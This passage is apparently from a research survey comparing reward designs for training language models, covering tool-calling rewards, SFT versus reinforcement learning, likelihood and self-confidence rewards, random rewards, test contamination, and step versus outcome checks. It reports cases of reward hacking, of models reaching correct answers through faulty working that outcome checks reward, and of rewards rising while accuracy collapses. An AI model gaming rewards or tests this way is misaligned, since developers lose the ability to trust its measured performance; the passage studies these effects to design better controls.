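| Change to the reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No function-name term | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −9.2 |
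| No allowance for extra calls | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 | −9.3 |
| No efficiency penalty at all | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −5.7 |

A penalty that started with the first extra call gave worse results than no penalty. This makes sense because an agent often has to look something up before it can act, and a strict budget penalizes those lookups. But most of the loss in each row comes from one benchmark and one training run. When the same researchers changed the model that writes the training conversations, Qwen3-4B's score on that benchmark fell by 6.4 points, and they considered the results within noise. By that standard, none of the drops in the first column is clearly real.

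TIER has no penalty for length, so any valid sequence of calls that reaches the right answer gets the full reward. This is fair to an agent that checks before acting, but it doesn't discourage pointless calls. A developer using a service that charges per request would have to add a length penalty.

Sometimes the model should make no call, because none of the tools fits or the user has left out something essential. For these cases, even the graded designs use a binary reward. PROVE and Laskar and colleagues both give 1 if the model makes no call and 0 if it makes any. PROVE's training set has 1,122 such examples out of 13,517, plus 1,500 in which the researchers hid a tool that the task needed, so that the model had to ask or explain.

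Abstention seems easy to damage. Under the original reward in *ToolRL*'s experiments, the 1.5B model recognised 56.4% of requests that no tool could serve. Three unrelated changes to the reward each reduced this figure, to 12.2% with the all-or-nothing version, to 16.4% when format counted as much as correctness, and to 4.5% with a bonus for longer reasoning. The larger Qwen model lost much less. In the BFCL comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues, the ToolRL-trained model recognised only 0.8% of such requests, although it had handled 92% of them correctly on DepthBench.

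A model that never called a tool would score 100% on abstention, so that score has to be read alongside how often the model makes a call when a tool fits. The untrained 1.5B model correctly made no call for 82.5% of the requests that no tool could serve, better than any trained version, but it made a call in only 44% of the cases where a tool did fit. As with the reward of Hao and colleagues, the abstention score does not depend on what the model writes instead of a call.

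### Imitation against reinforcement learning

A simpler alternative to all these designs is to fine-tune the model on the reference calls. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* is the most systematic comparison of the two approaches. It covers six Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with four sets of training data and three methods: SFT, GRPO, and SFT on half of the data followed by GRPO on the other half. For SFT, Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

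The training sets differ in ways that affected the results. Every request in xLAM needs a function call, and 54% need several at once. ToolACE contains several kinds of request, and 56% of its examples need no call. Glaive consists mostly of longer conversations, 73% of its examples need no call, and none needs several at once. The fourth set combines the other three. The program that computed the GRPO reward also scored the test responses, counting a response as correct if it reproduced all the reference calls.

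When the test requests came from the same source as the training data, SFT was best in 15 of 18 cases, GRPO in two, and the combination in one. This is a strong result for SFT because the test measured the same quantity that GRPO trains models to increase.

When the training and test sources differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 cases and SFT in 19. However, 18 of the 54 involve models trained on the mixture, which includes examples from the test's source. In the other 36, GRPO alone was best in 25. Across those 36, its lead over SFT had an average of 1.4 points and a median of 2.2, so it usually won by a little and sometimes lost by a lot. The averages over the six model sizes on the xLAM test show where the large differences came from.

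| Training data | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| xLAM | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| Mixture | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| ToolACE | 75.3 | 62.6 |
| Glaive | 64.8 | 76.5 |

SFT on Glaive made models worse at xLAM than they had been before training. The Glaive examples contained only single calls, so the models probably learned to stop after one. GRPO trains on responses sampled from the model itself, and models trained this way seem to have kept their tendency to make several calls. But GRPO on ToolACE did more damage at some sizes. The 4B model dropped from 76.6% to 41.4% and the 32B model from 78.3% to 57.0%, while the 8B and 14B models improved slightly. One possible cause is that more than half of the ToolACE examples give the full reward for making no call. Training on the mixture gave almost the same results with either method, and SFT needed far less compute.

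The scores on the other two tests are harder to interpret. If about 73% of the Glaive test requests need no call, as in its training data, a model that never called anything should get about 73% right, but no model scored above 48.3%. Either the measure doesn't give full credit for correctly making no call or the test set is quite different from the training set, so the xLAM results are the clearest.

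Other studies report a bigger advantage for reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples and tested on BFCL, which uses other tools:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues compared PROVE with SFT on the same data for four models and three benchmarks, and PROVE scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where SFT scored 22.5% and PROVE 16.8%. On τ²-bench, SFT lowered the scores of three of the four models, one of them by 14 points, while PROVE raised all four by 3.5 to 6.8 points.

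The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Qian and colleagues and Abdelaziz and colleagues measured transfer to new tools, where Laskar and colleagues also found GRPO slightly ahead. SFT also reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks in experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, so this weakness looks real. But the size of reinforcement learning's advantage also depends on how good the SFT model is. When Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, the 4B model's score on xLAM fell from 88.0% to 80.4%, and it scored below the untrained model on the other two tests. They point out that neither the ToolRL nor the Tool-N1 study made a systematic comparison with LoRA. In the PROVE study, the researchers chose a learning rate for each model's reinforcement learning from three candidates but gave every SFT run the same three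 epochs, so a better SFT run might have narrowed the gap.

Imitation was enough when the training examples resembled the requests the model would face, including in how many calls they needed and how often they needed none. Reinforcement learning helped more when the tools were unfamiliar or the task took many steps, with gains in those cases ranging from a point or two to more than twenty.

### What the results don't settle

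Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 32 billion. Several comparisons use only one run per setting, which makes small gains doubtful. Qwen3-8B diverged under PROVE at the usual learning rate. At a rate twenty times lower, its training reward stayed essentially flat, yet its τ²-bench score rose by 3.5 points. If a model can gain that much while its reward hardly changes, some of the other gains may also be due to chance.

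The services are simpler than real ones. DepthBench's tools always return the same output for the same input, and Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes trial calls are cheap, repeatable and safe, so a policy can't practise this way on a live payment system. The Booking.com replay answers any call that isn't in its store with a reply such as "No results found", even if the real site would have had an answer, so it can penalise a good search.

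Many of the tests also measure nearly the same thing as the reward. BFCL's single-turn tasks largely compare calls with references, as ToolRL's reward does. ToolRL also includes a less similar test, which has the model answer questions using a web search tool and scores only the final answer. The 7B model gained 16.4 points over its untrained version on BFCL but only 2.4 on this test, although the 1.5B model's gain stayed above 20. τ²-bench is also more independent of the reward, because it mainly checks the final state of a database, which PROVE's reward never checks.

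This also limits what we can conclude from the experiments about outcome measures. Tool-N1, ToolRL and the reward of Laskar and colleagues all check whether the model wrote the expected call. PROVE runs the calls but also compares them with a reference. Only Seq2SQL and TIER reward the result itself, and TIER needed three other checks as well before Qwen3-8B learned to chain calls.

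## Training experiments that replace the outcome check

Every reward in the function-calling experiments came from a program that checked the model's calls. Other researchers have replaced this check and kept the rest of the training procedure. They reward the probability that the model gives to a stored answer, reward the model's confidence in its own answer, or assign rewards at random. If a model improves just as much this way, training doesn't require checking each outcome, even if developers still use outcomes to measure the result. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics problems, so the researchers could still count correct answers afterwards.

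### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

If a problem asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a checker compares the model's final answer with 77. With a likelihood reward, the training software instead cuts the response off after the working, adds "77" and computes the probability the model gives to that continuation. This takes one pass through the model, and no program has to find and interpret the model's answer.

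Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several such rewards at Meta. For a prompt *p*, working *z* and reference answer *a*\*, the main ones are

$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi(a^\star \mid p, z), \qquad R_{\text{RLPR}} = \frac{1}{|a^\star|}\sum_{t}\pi(a^\star_t \mid p, z, a^\star_{<t}), \qquad R_{\log} = \log \pi(a^\star \mid p, z)$$

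VeriFree (2025) uses the probability that the model would write exactly the reference answer as its reward. On average this equals the reward from an exact-match check, but it doesn't depend on which answer the model samples. RLPR (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead, so one unlikely token lowers the reward only slightly. Suppose that after some reasoning the model gives 0.99 to every token of a 40-token reference call except the date, which gets 0.05. RLPR would give that reasoning a reward of 0.97. If different reasoning led the model to give every token 0.90, including the date, its reward would be only 0.90.

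Two other methods stay closer to perplexity. NOVER bases its reward on the perplexity of the reference answer given the working. JEPO averages the probability of the reference answer over several workings and then takes the logarithm of the average, because averaging the separate logarithms understates how likely the model is to reach the answer.

The logarithm changes how much each improvement counts. Suppose that better working raises the chance of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 on a hard problem, and from 0.1 to 1 on an easier one. The log-probability reward rises by ln 10, about 2.3, in both cases. A binary reward rises on average by 0.009 on the hard problem and 0.9 on the easier one, so the improvement on the easier problem counts a hundred times more. The improvement on the hard problem will often have no effect on the binary reward, because most groups will still contain no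 correct answer. The log-probability reward can be calculated for every working, however unlikely the correct answer is.

In log-probability training, the reward depends on the model's own weights, so the update has two parts. The first makes a chain of reasoning more probable if it led to a high reward. The second is SFT on the reference answer, which directly raises the probability of that answer after the reasoning.

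### Success and perplexity under each reward

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of short-answer mathematics problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). Their algorithm is close to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used groups of 32 rollouts and averaged each result over two runs. Their "binary" reward had three levels: 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. The SFT models learned to answer directly from the question, without writing out any reasoning.

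The first table gives the percentage of correct answers, with greedy decoding before the slash and plain sampling after it.

| Model and data | Untrained | SFT | Binary | VeriFree | RLPR | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 / 10.8 | 14.4 / 10.0 | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 / 16.6 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
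| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 / 5.2 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 / 11.0 | 11.5 / 6.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

The second gives perplexity on the reference answers.

| Model and data | Untrained | SFT | Binary | VeriFree | RLPR | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 67.3 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
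| Qwen, MATH | 8.9 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 137.3 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 13.1 | 2.1 | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With greedy decoding, the log-probability reward did slightly better than the binary one in three of the four pairings and slightly worse in the other. Only its lead of almost four points for Llama on DeepScaleR is large compared with the spread between runs. A reward built from a procedural statistic therefore trained these models about as well as counting correct answers, which is a real problem for the view that post-training needs to check outcomes.

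However, the result depends on the decoding method. With plain sampling, the binary reward was ahead in all four pairings, by 7 to 13 points. It was also ahead in three of the four greedy comparisons when Kwiatkowski and colleagues used groups of 4 rollouts instead of 32. JEPO, which they ran only with groups of 4, beat the binary reward in three of four pairings under greedy decoding and in none under sampling.

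The perplexity results support the case against choosing models by perplexity. Training with binary rewards left perplexity four to sixteen times higher than SFT did, but produced about three times as many correct answers. In three pairings, binary rewards still lowered perplexity below the untrained model's. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, however, they raised it from 13.1 to 34.9, while greedy success rose from 14.0% to 38.3%. A developer choosing by perplexity would have picked the SFT model, which had a success rate of 11.5%, and would have ranked the untrained model above the one trained with binary rewards. The comparison with SFT is somewhat unfair because the SFT models wrote no working, but the comparison with the untrained model doesn't have that problem.

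The perplexity is as high as 34.9 partly because it was computed from one working at a time. Averaging the model's probability for each answer over 32 workings before computing perplexity lowers it to about 10.8, which is still five times the SFT value.

Perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily, which explains most of the pattern. A log-probability reward distinguishes a 1% chance of the right answer from no chance at all much more sharply than a binary reward does, so it trains the model to keep some probability on several plausible answers. This also explains the drop under sampling, because the model will sometimes pick a wrong one.

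The success rates weaken the case that a binary check is the only good training signal. The perplexities, however, strengthen the case for measuring models by their success rates after reinforcement learning.

### Long answers without a checker

Likelihood rewards are attractive mainly because they work for tasks where no program can check the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried them on about 50,000 theorem proofs (NuminaProof) and about 50,000 general instructions (Alpaca), each with a long reference answer. On both datasets, they could measure only perplexity.

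| Model and data | Untrained | SFT | VeriFree | RLPR | Log-probability | JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 2.56 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 2.44 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.45 |

The model trained with VeriFree learned nothing from the proofs. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of around 10<sup>−112</sup>, so every working gets a reward indistinguishable from zero. Taking the logarithm turns that probability into about −257, and different workings can then get distinguishable rewards.

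But the models trained on log-probability only matched SFT, and they stopped reasoning to do it. Llama's reasoning on the proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, most of them formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with a higher probability of the reference answer at the start of training, which would train the model to write less. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. In the earlier JEPO study, the trained models did eventually beat SFT on long answers, but they were trained for about ten times as long with larger batches.

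These results are also weak evidence about whether the answers were good, because SFT and the log-probability reward both train the model to lower this perplexity, and nobody checked whether the proofs were valid.

An independent comparison found a similar tie on mathematics and science. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, trained Qwen2.5 models on general questions and mathematics. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the binary reward averaged 31.48% and the log-likelihood reward 31.49%, up from 28.76% before training. On four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the log-likelihood reward scored higher, at 36.37% against 34.56%. Their method applies the reward only to the working and doesn't directly raise the probability of the reference answer, so imitation of that answer can't explain the tie. However, they used greedy decoding, which favoured log-probability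 in the Meta experiments.

On general questions, a likelihood reward may separate right from wrong answers better than a checker does. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which RLPR's score did this with an area under the curve of about 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule-based checker scored 0.61, and a model used as a checker scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi also report that probability rewards are too low for correct paraphrases, and that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly.

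All of these methods replace the program that recognises a correct response, but they still need a reference answer. A likelihood reward also depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it isn't a verifiable reward in the full sense. For the call with Ana, the reward would be the log-probability of the stored `update_event` call after the model's reasoning. No software would run `update_event`, and a model whose reasoning led it to delete the event and create a new one would get little reward, as it would from an exact-match check.

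### Confidence and majority votes

Some researchers have also dropped the reference answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that come entirely from the model's own output. One of them is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own response *y* to a prompt *x*:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \mathrm{PPL}(y)$$

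One reward is higher when the model assigns higher probability to the tokens it writes. A similar reward is higher when entropy is lower, meaning that the model spreads its probability less widely over possible next tokens. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal across its vocabulary. Another reward is the probability of the entire response. Majority vote gives a reward of 1 to each rollout whose final answer is the most common in its group.

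Gupta and Joshi report that majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because a wrong rollout seldom matches a wrong majority answer, so it rightly gets no reward.

Even when 92% of rewards are accurate, training can still reinforce wrong answers. Suppose that two of sixteen rollouts for the sum of primes give the wrong answer 75, and the other fourteen each give a different wrong number. The most common answer is 75, so those two rollouts are rewarded and the other fourteen correctly get 0. The rewards are 87.5% accurate, but training makes only the two rollouts that answer 75 more likely.

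To study longer training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with true answers on three competition benchmarks, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run, in which the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps. He and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for the five rewards, but even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data.

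The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 12%, while a hundred have 0.003%. The entropy reward and the average log-probability led to repetition, which Macocco and colleagues also found to lower perplexity on generated text. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly.

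He and colleagues explain the rise and the fall with the same mechanism. Let *q* be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let β set the strength of the KL penalty. If each round of training went all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates cover only part of that distance each time, but they move in the same direction. The formula doesn't include correctness, so training makes the model more reliable if its most common answer is usually right, but more certain of its mistake if that answer is wrong.

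When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, the greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. Yet training on any of six problems where the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong still turned two unseen problems from wrong to right, so the effect of greater confidence can carry over to problems where the model's preferences are better. Training on small sets of problems also avoided the collapse, so these rewards may suit a brief adjustment to a particular set of questions.

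Pass@1, the success rate with one answer, may not reveal the damage. In a study of three models that Gupta and Joshi cite, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. Limited outside checking helps a great deal. In one study, true labels on 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. Another study required a Lean proof of the majority answer before rewarding it, and averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, against 35.56% with true answers.

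### Random and wrong rewards

A model's confidence at least has some connection with correctness, but a coin toss has none. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by rewarding rollouts at random. True rewards gave 29.1 points. The first version of the paper also reports several other rewards:

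| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| True answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

If training with the true reward brings a gain of 29.1 points and training with a reward assigned by coin toss brings 21.4, the information in the true reward accounts for at most 7.7 points of the gain in this comparison.

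Shao and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Gupta and Joshi add that those models improved little or got worse, and that most of the gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers disagree about the cause.

#### Clipping

With random rewards, a correct rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a wrong one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance because it limits changes to a token's probability in proportion to its current value. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.5 can gain up to 0.10, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to write out a program in their working, without running it, and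 this often leads them to the right answer. Random and other spurious rewards raised the share of responses containing such programs from 65% to over 90%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too weak to be a useful learning signal. They say clipping does make the policy more confident, but greater confidence alone doesn't raise accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so these gains aren't confined to Qwen-Math.

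#### Leaked test problems

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, and its problems and solutions are on the internet. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model had seen them by giving it the first 60% of each problem's text and asking it to continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
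|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading only that first part. On the newest benchmark, the share fell to 2.0%. This difference is hard to explain unless the older problems were in the model's training data. It also casts doubt on the AIME 2024 gain from majority voting, which involved the same model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model switch from working problems out to recalling stored answers.

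Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a benchmark of arithmetic expressions generated from random numbers and operations, which the model can't have seen before. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model beyond what it could do before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

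This is the best evidence in the dispute that a correct outcome signal matters. Wu and colleagues also say that it rules out mathematical strength as the explanation. That seems too strong, because the new benchmark differs from MATH-500 in more than its age. Its long chains of arithmetic require accurate calculation, while the competition problems in MATH-500 require a good plan, and a habit such as writing out a program may help much more with planning than with calculation.

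#### What the model could already do

According to Chen, Li and colleagues, spurious rewards can help a capable model even on problems it has not memorised. Two other papers also suggest that the match between a model and a task matters. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task, which the paper calls Operation and Counterfactual.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts that contained no problem, only an instruction to solve one followed by random tokens. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models can't have learned any mathematics from such prompts, so the training must have brought out something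 they could already do. Part of the gain may be due to the answer format, since the instruction also specified how to write the final line.

Some of the reported gains may come from poor starting scores. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the software puts the question in the official chat format, which those models never learned. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only recovered the score it had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the random-reward study by the same team, describes an odd prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, with no training. Chen, Li and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards didn't consistently help and could do harm.

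Leaked test problems probably explain much of Qwen2.5-Math's results on MATH-500, but they can't easily explain the OLMo 2 result or the gains that Chen, Li and colleagues report for Llama. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unsettled, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

### Controls for a claimed gain

A rise in the success rate after training with a checker therefore doesn't prove that the checker caused it. The most direct control is to repeat the run with random rewards, and again with a reward for format alone, keeping everything else the same. Correct verdicts can explain only the difference between the real run and those controls. The extra runs multiply the compute needed, but a smaller model or a shorter run may be enough to show whether there is a problem.

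The starting score needs to be measured as carefully as the final one. Developers should try the untrained model with several prompts, with and without the chat format, and with a few worked examples. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting, which requires no training. The program that extracts the answers can also affect the score. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of RLVR's gain outside the training domain is only a change of answer format, describes a fallback rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. When the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the usual extraction doesn't return one, the code looks for a letter elsewhere in the text.

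The test problems should be newer than the model or come from a generator. For older problems, a completion test like Wu and colleagues' can reveal leaks. Results should also hold in more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Among the function-calling experiments, DepthBench comes closest to a clean test because its requests are newly written.

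If the reward comes from the model itself, developers need to keep a set of problems with known answers and measure accuracy on it throughout training. A run that stops after 200 steps may look successful only because it ended before the collapse. For likelihood rewards, developers should report results with both greedy decoding and sampling, because switching between them reversed the ranking in the Meta experiments.

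## Comparisons of outcome checks with checks on each step

A program that checks only the final answer accepts any working that ends in the right answer, even if some steps are wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from one of its models. The task was to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical step "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12.

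Researchers call it outcome supervision when only the result earns the reward, and process supervision when someone or something judges each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the two rewards as

$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}], \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

where *x* is the problem and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the score for step *t*, given the steps *z* up to that point.

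A step score depends on whether a step is correct, whereas perplexity depends on how predictable its wording is, and a fluent step can be wrong. We therefore can't use the evidence against perplexity to decide whether to check steps or results. Process supervision and likelihood training overlap in SFT on worked solutions. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision, even though the training loss is a likelihood, because people wrote the steps that the model imitates.

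### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. One version imitated the human solutions. Another began with five worked examples in its prompt, sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. The team also trained two kinds of reward model to choose among sampled solutions, one on final answers and the other on human judgements of about 10,000 steps. Human raters then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system and looked for mistakes in the working.

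| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty working among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

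Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitation, and it needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But more of its right answers came with faulty working. The size of that difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If a fault counts only when both raters saw it, 4.8% of right answers had faulty working with imitation and 7.9% with training on final answers. If one rater is enough, the rates are 18.0% and 31.7%.

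In the last row, training on the outcome reward model's scores cut the rate of faulty working by more than half, although that model had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. A learned outcome model may therefore check steps without being trained to, which a program that compares answers can't do. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer.

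Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected far more step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these estimates, so a ten-step solution with 95% for every step scores about 60%. The highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well above the rates for majority voting and for a reward model trained on final answers.

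The step-trained model also led on 234 questions from exams newer than the models' training data. With 100 solutions per question, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The outcome-trained model did worse than the majority vote on all three Advanced Placement exams but scored higher overall because it did better on the harder competition questions.

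These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model saw the same solutions and only the labels differed, though the labels came from the large step-trained model instead of people. Reward models trained on step labels again did better, at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the earlier DeepMind result, because in their own data a little step supervision also did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

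Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about choosing among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train with both kinds of reward model, and after SFT the error rates were almost equal, with 12.7% wrong answers for the outcome version and 12.9% for the step version. Lightman and colleagues' experiment supports using step labels to train a reward model, but they compared the reward models using an outcome measure, the number of correct final answers.

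### Learned judges and written rules

DeepSeek tried learned step rewards early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and whether an intermediate step is correct is hard to judge. A learned judge also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's view, and has to be retrained as the policy changes. The first two difficulties affect any step check, but the third applies only if the judge is a model.

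Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, avoid all of these difficulties by choosing a task that comes with rules. Reviewers of medical evidence have to rate how likely each clinical trial is to be biased, and published guidelines divide the rating into questions and set rules for turning the answers into a label. For one kind of bias, the questions might be whether the trial assigned patients at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and whether the groups differed suspiciously at the start. If staff could foresee the assignments, the right label is "high risk". A model might miss this, wrongly report a suspicious difference between the groups, and still write "high risk". Because there are so few possible labels, models will often reach the right one from wrong answers, and a check on the label alone would reward them. Pronesti and colleagues also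 check the intermediate steps, using deterministic rules.

Models trained by Pronesti and colleagues scored up to 20% higher than the best existing models on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and 6.5% higher than models trained with an outcome reward. The 6.5% gain better indicates the value of step checks, because existing models differ in many other ways. The researchers also report that the final labels followed from the steps much more consistently. But few kinds of reasoning have an official decision path, so the method won't transfer easily to open mathematics problems.

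Other developers create the structure themselves. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first uses SFT to make the model write its reasoning in a predictable format, so that a program can extract each claim and compare it with known facts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step of a program against the input and output types the step declares. This method needs no step labels, but it can miss a wrong value of the right type, just as the schema check on a function call accepts a valid but wrong date.

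Some process rules are easy to check with a program even when the agent's reasoning is not. τ-bench, for example, requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes an order. A program that looked for the agent's request and the customer's reply before the update would catch most violations, although it would need some way to recognise a "yes".

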